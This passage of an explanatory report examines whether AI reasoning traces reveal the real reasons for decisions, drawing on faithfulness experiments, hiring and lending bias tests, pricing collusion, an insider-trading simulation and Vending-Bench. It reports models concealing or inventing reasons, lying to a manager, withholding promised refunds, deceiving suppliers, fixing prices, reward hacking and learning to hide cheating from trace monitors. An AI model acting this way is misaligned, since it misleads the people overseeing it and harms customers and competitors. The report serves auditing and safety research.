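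### What reaches the decision log

The rates above come from traces, which firms that rent their models usually cannot read, so their auditors have to rely on what the model writes afterwards, such as the answer, the decision log and the report to the owner. Young (2026) compared the two kinds of text in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*. He took 10,506 cases from the same experiment, all ones where a model had followed a hint, and searched both the trace and the answer for words connected with that hint.

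| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The gap between traces and answers varied widely by model. Hint words appeared in the trace but not the answer in 94.7% of Step-3.5-Flash's cases, compared with 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a hint word, although 93% of its traces did.

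These figures probably overstate how often models conceal a reason. The prompt told the models to select one answer, and in most cases with a large gap, the answer was a single letter. Step-3.5-Flash, for example, correctly reasoned that the right main bronchus is wider and more vertical than the left, noticed that the answer key gave a different answer, and replied "C". This reply omitted the real reason but didn't give a false one. The word search is also crude, because its list for consistency hints includes "consistent", which can easily appear in thousands of words of ordinary reasoning. The search found hint words in roughly 83% of those cases, whereas Sonnet found an acknowledgment in 35.5%.

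A smaller group of answers is more worrying because the model invented a justification. Young found these by closely reading more than 60 cases. One question concerned diabetic patients with urinary catheters. DeepSeek-R1's trace supported option B because high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, but the hint pointed to D. The final answer was D, justified by the claim that diabetics produce more dilute urine, which would leave fewer minerals to encrust a catheter. Young found no such argument in the trace. In another case, GPT-OSS-120B's trace included a plan for what to leave out: "I will not explicitly state 'D is false' in the final reasoning".

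An AI manager's decision log resembles these answers more than the traces, because the manager writes it for a reader after reasoning. An entry could therefore give price as the reason for choosing supplier B even though price never came up in the trace. An auditor would need both the log and the trace to spot the mismatch. In the 11.8% of cases where neither text contained a hint word, even the full trace might not have helped.

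### Cues in emails and tool results

An AI manager is more likely to come across a fact in an inbox or a database and draw its own conclusion than to be told which option to choose. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the first situation. They asked 15 open-weight models for views on contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave them material that revealed the user's leanings.

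The researchers gave the model either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw evidence of it, such as emails, Slack messages or browsing history. They put this material either in the user's message or in a tool result, with identical wording in both places. They kept only the cases in which the model took a position with the material and had no firm position without it. Among the answers that followed the preference, they measured how often the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer. A passing mention of the preference did not count.

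All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the material came through a tool than when it came in a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw evidence. The difference between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. In a separate check on 11 of the models, each identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time, so the omissions were not simply failures to recognize it.

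In the supplier case, the complaint is in a raw email that the AI manager retrieves with a tool, which combines the two conditions under which the traces disclosed less. A firm might respond by instructing the manager to name the source of any information it uses. When Gema and colleagues tried such an instruction, the gap in disclosure between user messages and tool results narrowed on seven models, though on Qwen 3.5 this was mostly because disclosure fell for user messages. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points in either direction.

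The experiment differs from real purchasing. The models gave opinions and spent no money, and the researchers wrote the tool call, so no model had to decide to open the inbox. The absolute rates also varied between two judges, although both found the same main pattern.

### Whether the answer depends on the trace

A hint test shows whether a known cause appears in the trace, but not whether the trace affected the answer. To test that, researchers damage the trace and see whether the answer changes.

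Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for its answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Written reasoning also improved accuracy more on algebra, where it raised the model's score from 28% to 43%, than on the easiest science set, where the model scored 96% with or without it. A second test, which inserted mistakes into the reasoning, ranked the tasks in almost the same order by how much the answers depended on the reasoning.

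Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning helped for reasons other than its content. Replacing it with rows of dots gave the model more text to process but did not improve its accuracy. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which is evidence against a hidden code in the phrasing. Their model typically wrote about four sentences, far fewer than current reasoning models write.

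Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used a stricter test of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. For questions the model had answered correctly, they changed one step in the reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. They might change a 2 to a 7 in a calculation, or insert a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. The model could ignore the change, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer, which would show that the answer depended on the text.

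The experiment tested three small models on school maths problems (GSM8K), MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks. The table shows how often each model followed the error, with its ordinary accuracy in brackets.

| Model | School maths | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
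| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Each model followed errors more often on the tasks it found harder. Jia and Mu used different kinds of error on different tasks, but that does not fully explain the pattern for Gemma. When they altered only numbers, Gemma followed the error in 3.9% of cases on school maths and 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic. Even within MMLU, where every question has the same format, its rate ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology questions to 53.7% on global facts questions.

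The exact rates are less certain. Jia and Mu had two people label a sample of Gemma's continuations. On a random subset of that sample, the two people's labels gave a BIG-Bench Hard rate of 24%, compared with 44% from the paper's own labels. Both sets of labels ranked the tasks in the same order. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the only one of the three models with special training in reasoning, seldom followed errors on any task. AI managers are likely to use reasoning models, but much larger ones than any in this experiment.

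A model that ignores a corrupted step may still have written an accurate original trace. It might have solved the problem internally in the way the trace described, without needing the text. Jia and Mu acknowledge that their test cannot rule this out.

### Reasoning after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict a model's final answer at any point in the trace. The probe used the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. They also interrupted the model and made it answer, and they had another AI model read the trace so far and judge whether the trace had indicated an answer.

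The experiment tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU, the probe could often predict the final answer almost from the start, long before the reader could find it in the text. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in option B hardly changed.

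The result was different on GPQA Diamond, the harder science set, where DeepSeek-R1's probe and the reader of its trace both started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the two rates of improvement, where zero means that the text keeps pace with the activations. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so the text still lagged behind the activations on the harder set.

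Passages in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked or reconsidered were more informative than others. They appeared about twice as often per step in traces where the probe's confidence was lower. In a question about Python, the probe's top answer was at first the one for an old version of the language, then changed at about the point where the model wrote that the question concerned Python 3. An auditor might therefore give some weight to a change of mind in a trace. But Boppana and colleagues did not find that such passages consistently came before or after the shifts in confidence, so the text may not show when the model settled on its answer.

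They warn that traces may be unreliable for "auditing why a decision was made". Their results show that the model could have reached its choice before it wrote most of its reasons. They do not show that the reasons in the early-settled traces were false, since the probe predicts the model's answer but not what led to it.

### Unfaithful but still informative

Researchers disagree about how much these failures matter. Jia and Mu include in the sceptics' evidence the view, which they cite to Barez and colleagues (2025) and others, that reasoning models are more faithful than ordinary ones but far from perfect. Sceptics argue that if traces omit a cause that researchers planted, a reader has little reason to trust them about unplanted causes.

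Two replies from 2025 dispute how broadly these findings apply. According to Young, Von Arx and colleagues at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, argued that traces can be informative even when unfaithful. Emmons and colleagues argued that models struggle to evade monitors when they need written reasoning to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) attributes to both groups the similar view that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

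When a hint names the answer, a model can copy it without any working and write anything in the trace. Planning a theft from a firm's accounts over several weeks would be different, because the agent would have to keep track of balances, dates and approvals, and much of that would probably have to appear in text. So even if models rarely mention the hints in these tests, their traces may still reveal complicated misconduct.

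Young's own results illustrate the first reply. In the cases where the professor's opinion swayed the model, the combined classifier accepted 97.3% of traces, nearly all of them because they mentioned the professor. Sonnet classified only 53.9% as treating the opinion as a reason. Searching the traces for mentions of the professor would therefore find almost every case, even though reading them as explanations would often mislead. An auditor who searched an AI manager's traces for mentions of complaints would likewise need the traces only to mention the complaints, not to present them as reasons.

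How well this would work depends on how often it raises false alarms, which Young's rates don't show because they cover only cases in which the hint succeeded. If the traces also mention the professor whenever the model ignores him, a search would return nearly every trace and the auditor would learn little. A firm would need to know how often its AI manager mentions complaints that don't affect its orders.

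Jia and Mu add that monitoring may fail on easy tasks because the model ignores its own reasoning, and on hard tasks because the model acts on a mistake before a monitor can step in. Only the first problem affects an auditor, who reads the trace months later. Traces from hard tasks are more promising as audit evidence, because the written reasoning is more likely to have affected the result.

### What this implies for management decisions

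Many management decisions require little calculation, such as approving an invoice that matches its purchase order, reordering a part when stock runs low or choosing the supplier with fewer late deliveries. An AI manager's reasoning trace may therefore have little effect on them. This is an inference, because none of these experiments tested purchasing or any other work of an AI manager.

Cutting the trace short, corrupting it and reading the activations are three different methods, and the results of all three suggest that written reasoning matters less on tasks the model finds easy. But the researchers used questions with correct answers, so they could measure difficulty by how often the model was right. A choice between a cheap supplier and a reliable one has no correct answer, so its difficulty can't be measured that way. The choice may take little computation and still depend on how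 the model weighs price against reliability in writing.

Larger decisions may also have easy and hard parts. Comparing 40 quotes with different currencies, freight costs and delivery dates takes a lot of arithmetic, and the final ranking probably depends on the figures in the trace. Marking down a supplier for complaining to a regulator requires no calculation. An auditor might therefore find that the calculations in a trace affected the order but the passage about motive did not. That would make the trace less useful, since the auditor can check the calculations from other records.

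A firm that runs its own model could get more direct evidence by cutting its AI manager's traces short. If the manager chose supplier B just as often after one sentence of reasoning as after two pages, its choice did not depend on the rest. The two pages might still describe its reasons correctly, as Lanham and colleagues note about reasoning that a model writes after its conclusion is certain. A firm that has only an encrypted copy of the trace could not run this test.

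A firm also cannot simply look up a faithfulness rate for the model it rents. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure them differently, and Google DeepMind does not report such tests systematically in its safety framework reports. Outsiders can supply some of the missing evidence. Mayne and colleagues evaluated 18 frontier models, and Boppana and colleagues cite that work as evidence that a model's explanations help predict its behaviour. Such explanations could help an auditor predict how an AI manager will treat the next supplier, even if they leave something out.

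Any rate from a hint test would also need careful interpretation, because the test is artificial. Young's hints always favoured a wrong answer and often stated it. In a real purchasing file, good and bad reasons can favour the same decision, as supplier A's late deliveries and its complaint do. If the late deliveries alone were enough to move the order, removing the complaint would not change the decision, and a hint test would discard the case. Experiments on hiring and lending use files closer to real ones, with several plausible reasons for each decision.

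## Experiments on hiring, lending, pricing and trading decisions

A job application usually contains enough facts to justify either an interview or a rejection, so a model can give a plausible reason for either choice. As in a hint test, researchers can find out what mattered by changing one fact and checking whether the decision changes. Economists had already tested human employers this way. In 2003, Bertrand and Mullainathan compared how employers treated applicants with names like Emily and Greg with how they treated applicants with names like Lakisha and Jamal.

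### Hiring with realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models 111 résumés from the information technology sector and asked whether to interview each candidate. They varied only the details that signalled the candidate's race (Black or white) and gender (male or female). Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias.

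With short prompts, the instructions seemed to work. Four models with downloadable weights chose Black and white candidates for interview at rates less than 2 percentage points apart. The researchers then added details a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. For one model, Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for written reasoning first removed these gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

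Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written justifications for references to race and gender in the conditions where interview rates clearly differed, and had GPT-4o read them too. Neither method found any. Those models reasoned only when asked to, so the researchers also tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning switched on. It selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white and male ones. For 63 résumés, its decision changed when the demographic signal changed, and none of the traces mentioned race or gender as a factor.

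Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases about wanting people from all backgrounds that came from Meta's careers page, and found gaps of similar size. An auditor who had the saved prompts might have blamed those phrases for the gaps.

They found better evidence in the activations of the four downloadable models. They identified patterns that corresponded to race and gender, then shifted each activation to the midpoint between the two groups. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. This suggests that the models' internal representations of race and gender had affected the decisions, although the models' text never mentioned either. The same change reduced the gaps when the résumés had no names and signalled race only through membership of a college's alumni network. A firm that rents its model cannot run this test because the test requires access to the activations.

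### Searching for factors that models don't mention

Karvonen and Marks knew which factors they wanted to test. An auditor of an AI-run lender may not. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. One language model reads 30 files and suggests facts that might affect the decision. Software then produces two versions of many files, one with the fact and one without, and the model under test decides both. The effect of the fact is the difference between two acceptance rates:

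Δ = acceptance rate with the fact − acceptance rate without it

The software reports a fact as an unmentioned factor if the fact pushes decisions in one direction more often than chance would explain and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 hiring files, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table gives the hiring and loan results.

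| Decision | Fact that raised the acceptance rate | Models affected | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female candidate | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 points |
| Hiring | Black candidate, usually signalled by name | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 points |
| Hiring | Ability to speak Spanish | 1 | 4.0 points |
| Loan | Female applicant | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 points |
| Loan | Proficient English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
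| Loan | Formal writing | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 points |
| Loan | Minority ethnicity | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| Loan | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 points |

The religion effect came from Claude Sonnet 4. One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude rejected one, citing too much debt relative to income. It approved the other, which had the same ratio, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the debt. An auditor checking either decision against the file would have found the figures correct, and could have seen the fault only by comparing the two decisions. Across the applications where the decision changed, Claude cited religion in 12.4% of its responses.

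These results are better evidence about a lender's decisions as a whole than about any single decision. An effect of 3.7 percentage points across 2,500 applications is about 92 extra approvals. But decisions changed in both directions, and the researchers collected only one answer per version, so some changes may have been due to chance. Claude's preference explains the extra approvals but doesn't identify which applicants benefited. A rejected applicant who wanted to know the reason would need tests on her own file.

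The results also don't show how often models disclose what influences them, because the table lists only factors the models rarely cited. In hiring, the models did discuss some other factors that affected their decisions, including how close the candidate lived and whether the candidate had worked abroad.

A test with planted biases gives the method some support. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain facts, either secretly or openly. The software detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and raised no false alarms about the 40 open ones. But in the main study, the 95% confidence intervals for about a third of the detected effects include zero, so some of the smaller effects may not be real. Arcuschin and colleagues also warn that the rewritten files may differ in more than the intended fact, which could affect the apparent direction of a bias.

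Grok 4.1 Fast wrote about demographics far more than the other models. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. For instance, Grok noted that an applicant called Shanice probably belonged to an underrepresented minority. In loan files it often added that such facts were irrelevant. The software counted these dismissals as citing the factor, so Grok's record overstates how often it gave its real reasons. Still, an auditor could search Grok's traces for cases worth re-examining, and the same search would be much less useful with GPT-4.1's.

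In a comparison by Arcuschin and colleagues, the reasoning model QwQ-32B was no more open about its loan decisions than an ordinary model from the same family. For both models, the software excluded almost the same share of factors because the model had mentioned them (97.0% and 97.2%), and it found the same number of factors that the model had not mentioned.

### Written plans as evidence of a pricing strategy

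Hiring and loan decisions each take one step, but pricing goes on for months, so an agent with a pricing strategy has to store it between decisions. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) used pricing agents' notes to study why the agents charged high prices.

In one experiment, two simulated firms competed, each with its own GPT-4 agent. In each of 300 periods, an agent saw its costs, both firms' recent prices, and its own sales and profits. It then set a price and wrote down its plans and insights, which the software returned to it in the next period. The agents' instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no suggestion to cooperate with the other firm. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

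The researchers ran the simulation 42 times, half with a prompt that repeated the importance of profit and half with one that pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The profit prompt led to higher prices than the other prompt, and to combined profits close to a monopolist's. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit version with GPT-5.2. With prices scaled so that each unit costs 1, the model charged 1.79 on average, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

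To find out why, the researchers split the GPT-4 agents' plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The profit prompt produced 49% of all sentences but about 60% of those about avoiding a price war.

That is only a correlation, so the researchers also intervened. They reset a simulation to one of its early periods, replaced the agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights and let it set the price again. In 3,024 trials, this raised the price by an average of 0.039 on the same scale. In another 4,032 trials, they inserted sentences about undercutting the competitor, and the price fell by 0.038. They erased the insights in both sets of trials, so that step cannot account for the opposite results.

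This is stronger evidence than a hiring trace provides, because the researchers showed that the plan's content affected the price. The effect makes sense because the agent's notes are part of the input to its next decision. When Fish and colleagues had a single GPT-4 agent set prices without a competitor, it settled on the monopoly price in all 12 runs with its notes and in six of 12 without them. An auditor should therefore ask for an AI manager's working notes as well as its logs. The notes are usually stored in full on the firm's own systems, unlike the trace of a rented model.

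The notes are less reliable as a measure of how much a reason mattered. Fish and colleagues tried a third prompt, which told the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. These agents mentioned price wars in their plans slightly more often than agents given the profit prompt, although the difference could be chance. Yet they did not charge the most. Their average price was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 from the prompt about selling more.

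The notes were also incomplete. Inserting a sentence about price wars raised the price by 0.058 for agents with the prompt about selling more, but by only 0.020 for those with the profit prompt. Fish and colleagues infer that the profit-prompt agents already tended to avoid price wars, mostly without writing this down. If so, an auditor who searched the plans for mentions of price wars would have found the strategy but underestimated how widely the agents used it.

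Asking the model directly would not have helped. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude with others, and the answer was no. A shop owner might accept that answer in good faith and still charge collusive prices. Regulators may not accept this as an excuse. The researchers quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

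### The trader and its manager

Unlike the pricing agents, the agent in a 2023 simulation by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn reports to a manager. The agent, Alpha, manages investments for a fictional firm, WhiteStone. It receives a tip about an unannounced merger, and the scenario makes clear that management would not approve of trading on it. In the best-known case, Alpha makes the trade, discusses the tip in its private reasoning and gives its manager, Amy, a different reason for the trade.

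Researchers still use the scenario with other models. *When Agents Collude* (2026) includes a transcript from the small model Llama-3.1-8B. After making the trade, the model reasons that its report "should not explicitly mention the insider information". The report attributes the decision to public market data and market sentiment. When Amy asks whether it knew about the merger beforehand, the model reasons that it must avoid discussing the tip, and answers that it relied "solely" on public information.

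An auditor with only the report and the answer would have two consistent but misleading statements. An auditor could detect this from the trace, which contains both the tip and the decision to leave it out. But this is one transcript, chosen to illustrate concealment, so it does not show how often a trace would reveal this much.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a more systematic version, which also varies what the manager already knows. This helps show whether a false answer is a lie. If a model denied the tip just as often to a manager who knew about it as to one who didn't, its denials would be weak evidence that it meant to mislead her. The agent receives the tip in every version, so the comparison measures how honest the model is about the tip. Measuring how much the tip affected the trade would require a version without it, as in the hiring experiments.

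### A simulated year of selling drinks

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a longer simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a vending machine business by ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and answering customers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run rival machines and can email each other.

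The simulations have produced several cases in which a model's reasoning contradicts what it told someone else. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer, then reasoned that "every dollar matters" and did not pay. An Inc. newsletter puts the refund at $3.50. With only the customer's email and the payment record, the missing refund could look like an oversight, but the reasoning shows that the model decided not to pay it.

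TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens, with no clear penalty.

Suppliers and competitors received false statements too. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. Its reasoning about a rival includes the phrase "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." In other simulations that Andon Labs ran internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

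Sometimes the action log is enough to catch deception. In a July 2026 test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that the three competing models sell drinks for at least $2.15. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that when the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) adds that the models had been emailing each other under pseudonyms. The emails and the price list prove the agreement and the breach without the reasoning trace. The trace could still help establish whether Sol intended to break the agreement when it proposed it or changed its mind afterwards.

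Reasoning can also distinguish two models that behave equally well. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, another Andon Labs post, describes Claude Opus 4.8 turning down price-fixing because it was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had turned it down because "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion." Both refused, so their action logs would look alike in this respect. If the stated reasons are real, Opus 4.8 might behave differently where it expected no penalty. Testing this would require changing only the penalty, but the post relies on reading the reasoning instead.

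An AI manager can sincerely give a false reason for its decision. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed that its orders had arrived, could not stock the machine and decided that the system had failed. It announced by email that it was closing the business, then complained of unauthorized charges when the daily fees continued. Comparing these messages with the trace would uncover no deception, because they match its mistaken belief. An auditor would need the delivery record to find the mistake.

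These cases come from simulations with no real customers, and at least one model, Opus 4.8, sometimes reasoned about what punishment the designers might have programmed. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may be more likely to cheat, to write about cheating, or both.

### Which reasons appear in the trace

The traces in these experiments revealed deliberate plans more readily than biases. Claude 4 Sonnet never mentioned race or gender when it changed its decision on 63 résumés, while the trading and vending agents wrote openly about hiding a tip and keeping a customer's money. This fits the argument by Emmons and colleagues that models struggle to evade monitors when a task requires written reasoning, since a model can prefer one kind of applicant without any written reasoning.

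No study has measured both in the same models, though, and the evidence for plans is weaker than it looks. Karvonen and Marks counted every résumé on which the decision changed, but someone selected the passages quoted in the trading transcript and the vending posts, often because they were striking. An agent that kept a cartel going without writing about it would have left no passage to quote. The pricing experiment suggests this can happen, since its agents seemed to avoid price wars but rarely mentioned them in their plans.

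It is also unclear whether the hiring models failed to detect the influence of race and gender or left it out of what they wrote. Developers train models not to discriminate, and that training could make models less likely to mention race without stopping race from affecting their decisions. Grok often commented on demographics, which shows that models can differ greatly in what they write about the same kind of file.

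A trace is more reliable than a report to a superior only when the trace contains the real reason for the decision. In the trading transcript, the trace contained that reason and the report omitted it. In the hiring experiments, neither the trained reasoning nor the justifications written on request mentioned race or gender, so obtaining the trace would not have helped an auditor. Models can also report candidly. Claude World, a site for users of Claude that summarises Andon Labs' findings, reports that Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its strategies in a year-end reflection.

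In the supplier case, the result could depend on how the complaint influenced the AI manager. If reading the email made supplier A seem less attractive, both the trace and the owner's report might mention only late deliveries. If the manager decided to drop A as a warning to other suppliers, the trace would more likely contain that plan, though the report might still give late deliveries as the reason.

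## Training experiments on reasoning that is monitored or graded

A hiring model that never mentions race may have learned in training to leave it out. The hiring experiments could not show this because they used models that were already trained. Other researchers have trained models with different rewards and measured how the reasoning traces changed.

Most of these experiments used reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, software gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what the high-scoring attempts did. A badly designed reward can teach the model to collect points without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model rewarded for passing two software tests might write a program that only returns the two expected answers.

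The automated monitors that developers already run on traces can look for such cheating, and developers could subtract points whenever a monitor finds some.

### Penalising what the trace admits

Suppose a firm trains its AI manager to save money, but the firm's policy bans the cheapest supplier. Buying from that supplier earns 10 points, and buying from the best permitted supplier earns 6. The firm deducts 5 points from a banned purchase if a monitor finds a mention of the ban in the trace. A banned purchase then earns 5 points if the trace mentions the ban, which is less than a permitted purchase earns, but it still earns 10 if the trace doesn't. If the model ever makes a banned purchase without mentioning the ban, training will favour that behaviour over both alternatives.

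Reasoning that no longer reveals a behaviour, although the behaviour continues, is usually called obfuscated. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave the first clear demonstration of obfuscation in 2025. They put a monitor's reading of the trace into the reward, and the model learned to keep cheating while showing less of it in its traces. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, summarise the finding as a penalty that can suppress the visible evidence faster than the behaviour.

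Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, measured the effect on three tasks, each with a deliberate flaw in the reward. In the first, the model wrote small Python programs that had to pass two tests it could see, and a hidden third test exposed programs that worked only for those two. In the second, a maths checker accepted either the correct answer or any negative number. In the third, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language that lets software check proofs, and earned its reward if the translation compiled, even if its meaning had changed.

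The monitor read the prompt and the trace but not the output. The model earned points only for the task in some runs, while in others it earned extra points when the monitor judged its trace honest. The table shows results at the end of training for models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

| Task | Reward | Attempts that cheated | Monitor verdicts that were right |
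|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Task only | 96% | 92% |
| Python | Task and monitor | 72% | 28% |
| Maths | Task only | 99% | 32% |
| Maths | Task and monitor | 97% | 6% |
| Lean | Task only | 85% | 16% |
| Lean | Task and monitor | 98% | 1% |

When the monitor was part of the reward, nearly every maths attempt cheated, and the monitor classified nearly all of them as honest. The monitor did some good in the Python experiment, where cheating fell from 96% to 72% and the share of programs that really worked rose from 3% to 25%. But the model cheated less and less only for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating, so a firm that reviewed the project at step 400 would have judged it a success.

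The traces also stayed easy to read. Anwar and colleagues had another model score them from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person could follow them) and coverage (whether they contained the reasoning needed to reach the output). The Lean traces from the runs with a monitor scored 4.0 for legibility but less than 1 for coverage, so an auditor who checked only legibility would not have noticed the missing reasoning.

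The cheating rates don't show how often a model would cheat unprompted, because the maths prompt hinted that negative answers would earn more, and the researchers had first trained the Python model on examples of cheating. Including a monitor in the reward also doesn't always produce obfuscation. When Anwar and colleagues repeated the maths task with a different monitor, the model stayed mostly honest in two of three runs and learned to evade the monitor in the third. This monitor's instructions described the flaw in the checker, but an auditor will seldom know in advance which flaw to describe.

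### Traces that nobody graded

In the maths and Lean rows of the table, the monitor was right only 32% and 16% of the time, respectively, when training rewarded the task alone. Training had not penalised these traces, yet they read like genuine attempts at the problem, often with correct intermediate steps, before an output that exploited the flaw. Gemma-4-12B, a newer and larger model, behaved the same way on Lean. The monitor's accuracy fell from 73% at the start of the model's training to 17% at the end, and to 2% in runs that also rewarded a clean trace.

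A likely explanation is that rewarding the output changes the trace only to the extent that the trace helps produce that output. A model can write a negative number without reasoning first, so its reasoning can stay the same and be unrelated to the answer.

Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested this more directly in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They trained two copies of each model, one on a reward that matched the instructions and one on a reward that favoured something else. One of their three tasks resembled a purchasing decision. The model read two answers to the same question, one from Google's Gemini and one from Anthropic's Claude, and divided a preference score between them. Human readers had liked the two answers equally, so the correct split was even. The faulty reward favoured a score of 0.9 for Gemini's answer, regardless of its content.

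The models learned to favour Gemini in at least 93% of cases, and their traces rarely discussed where the answers came from. A more capable monitor found no more of these cases than a weaker one, because the traces did not contain the evidence. In another task, models reasoned about keeping to a word limit and then wrote up to three times that many words. Across all three tasks, the monitor flagged only 18% of the cheating attempts.

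Yan and Hewitt attribute this to the model mostly reasoning about what its prompt mentions while it learns to do what is rewarded. An AI manager trained on a reward that happened to favour one vendor might do the same. If it were prompted to compare vendors on price and quality, its traces would contain that comparison, but its orders would go to the favoured vendor. Even when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, so that the model was breaking no stated instruction, the traces were on average about as uninformative as before.

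Two other groups found that grading only the outputs can obfuscate the reasoning traces. Yan and Hewitt report Drori and colleagues' (2025) explanation that the same model writes both the reasoning and the output, so training it to write outputs that look good can affect how it writes its reasoning. Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that obfuscation learned this way can carry over to tasks outside the training. This effect matters more for an AI-run firm than the effect of penalizing the trace itself, because a firm that rents its model can rarely read the trace but can always grade the decision log.

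Some rewards for the trace are harmless. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases, in which the rewards for the trace and the outcome are aligned, unrelated or in conflict. A purchasing firm might reward its manager for working out the full delivered cost of each quote. That reward is aligned with the outcome reward because knowing the full cost also helps the manager save money. A reward for short sentences would probably be unrelated to savings. In the banned supplier example, the rewards conflict because the manager earns the most reward by doing something that the trace reward penalises it for discussing. Zhou and Tao report that in such conflicts the model can stop discussing the unwanted behaviour but continue it.

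Technical training settings may also affect whether a trace is accurate. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK's AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a programming task and asked the models not to exploit them. The models learned to do so anyway. In one run, which used a common penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, the trace did not match what the model did. In another run, without the penalty, the trace described the cheating accurately. The researchers call the work preliminary, and two runs can't establish a general rule, but a firm's engineers could easily choose such a setting without considering how it affects the audit.

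### Training that makes traces informative again

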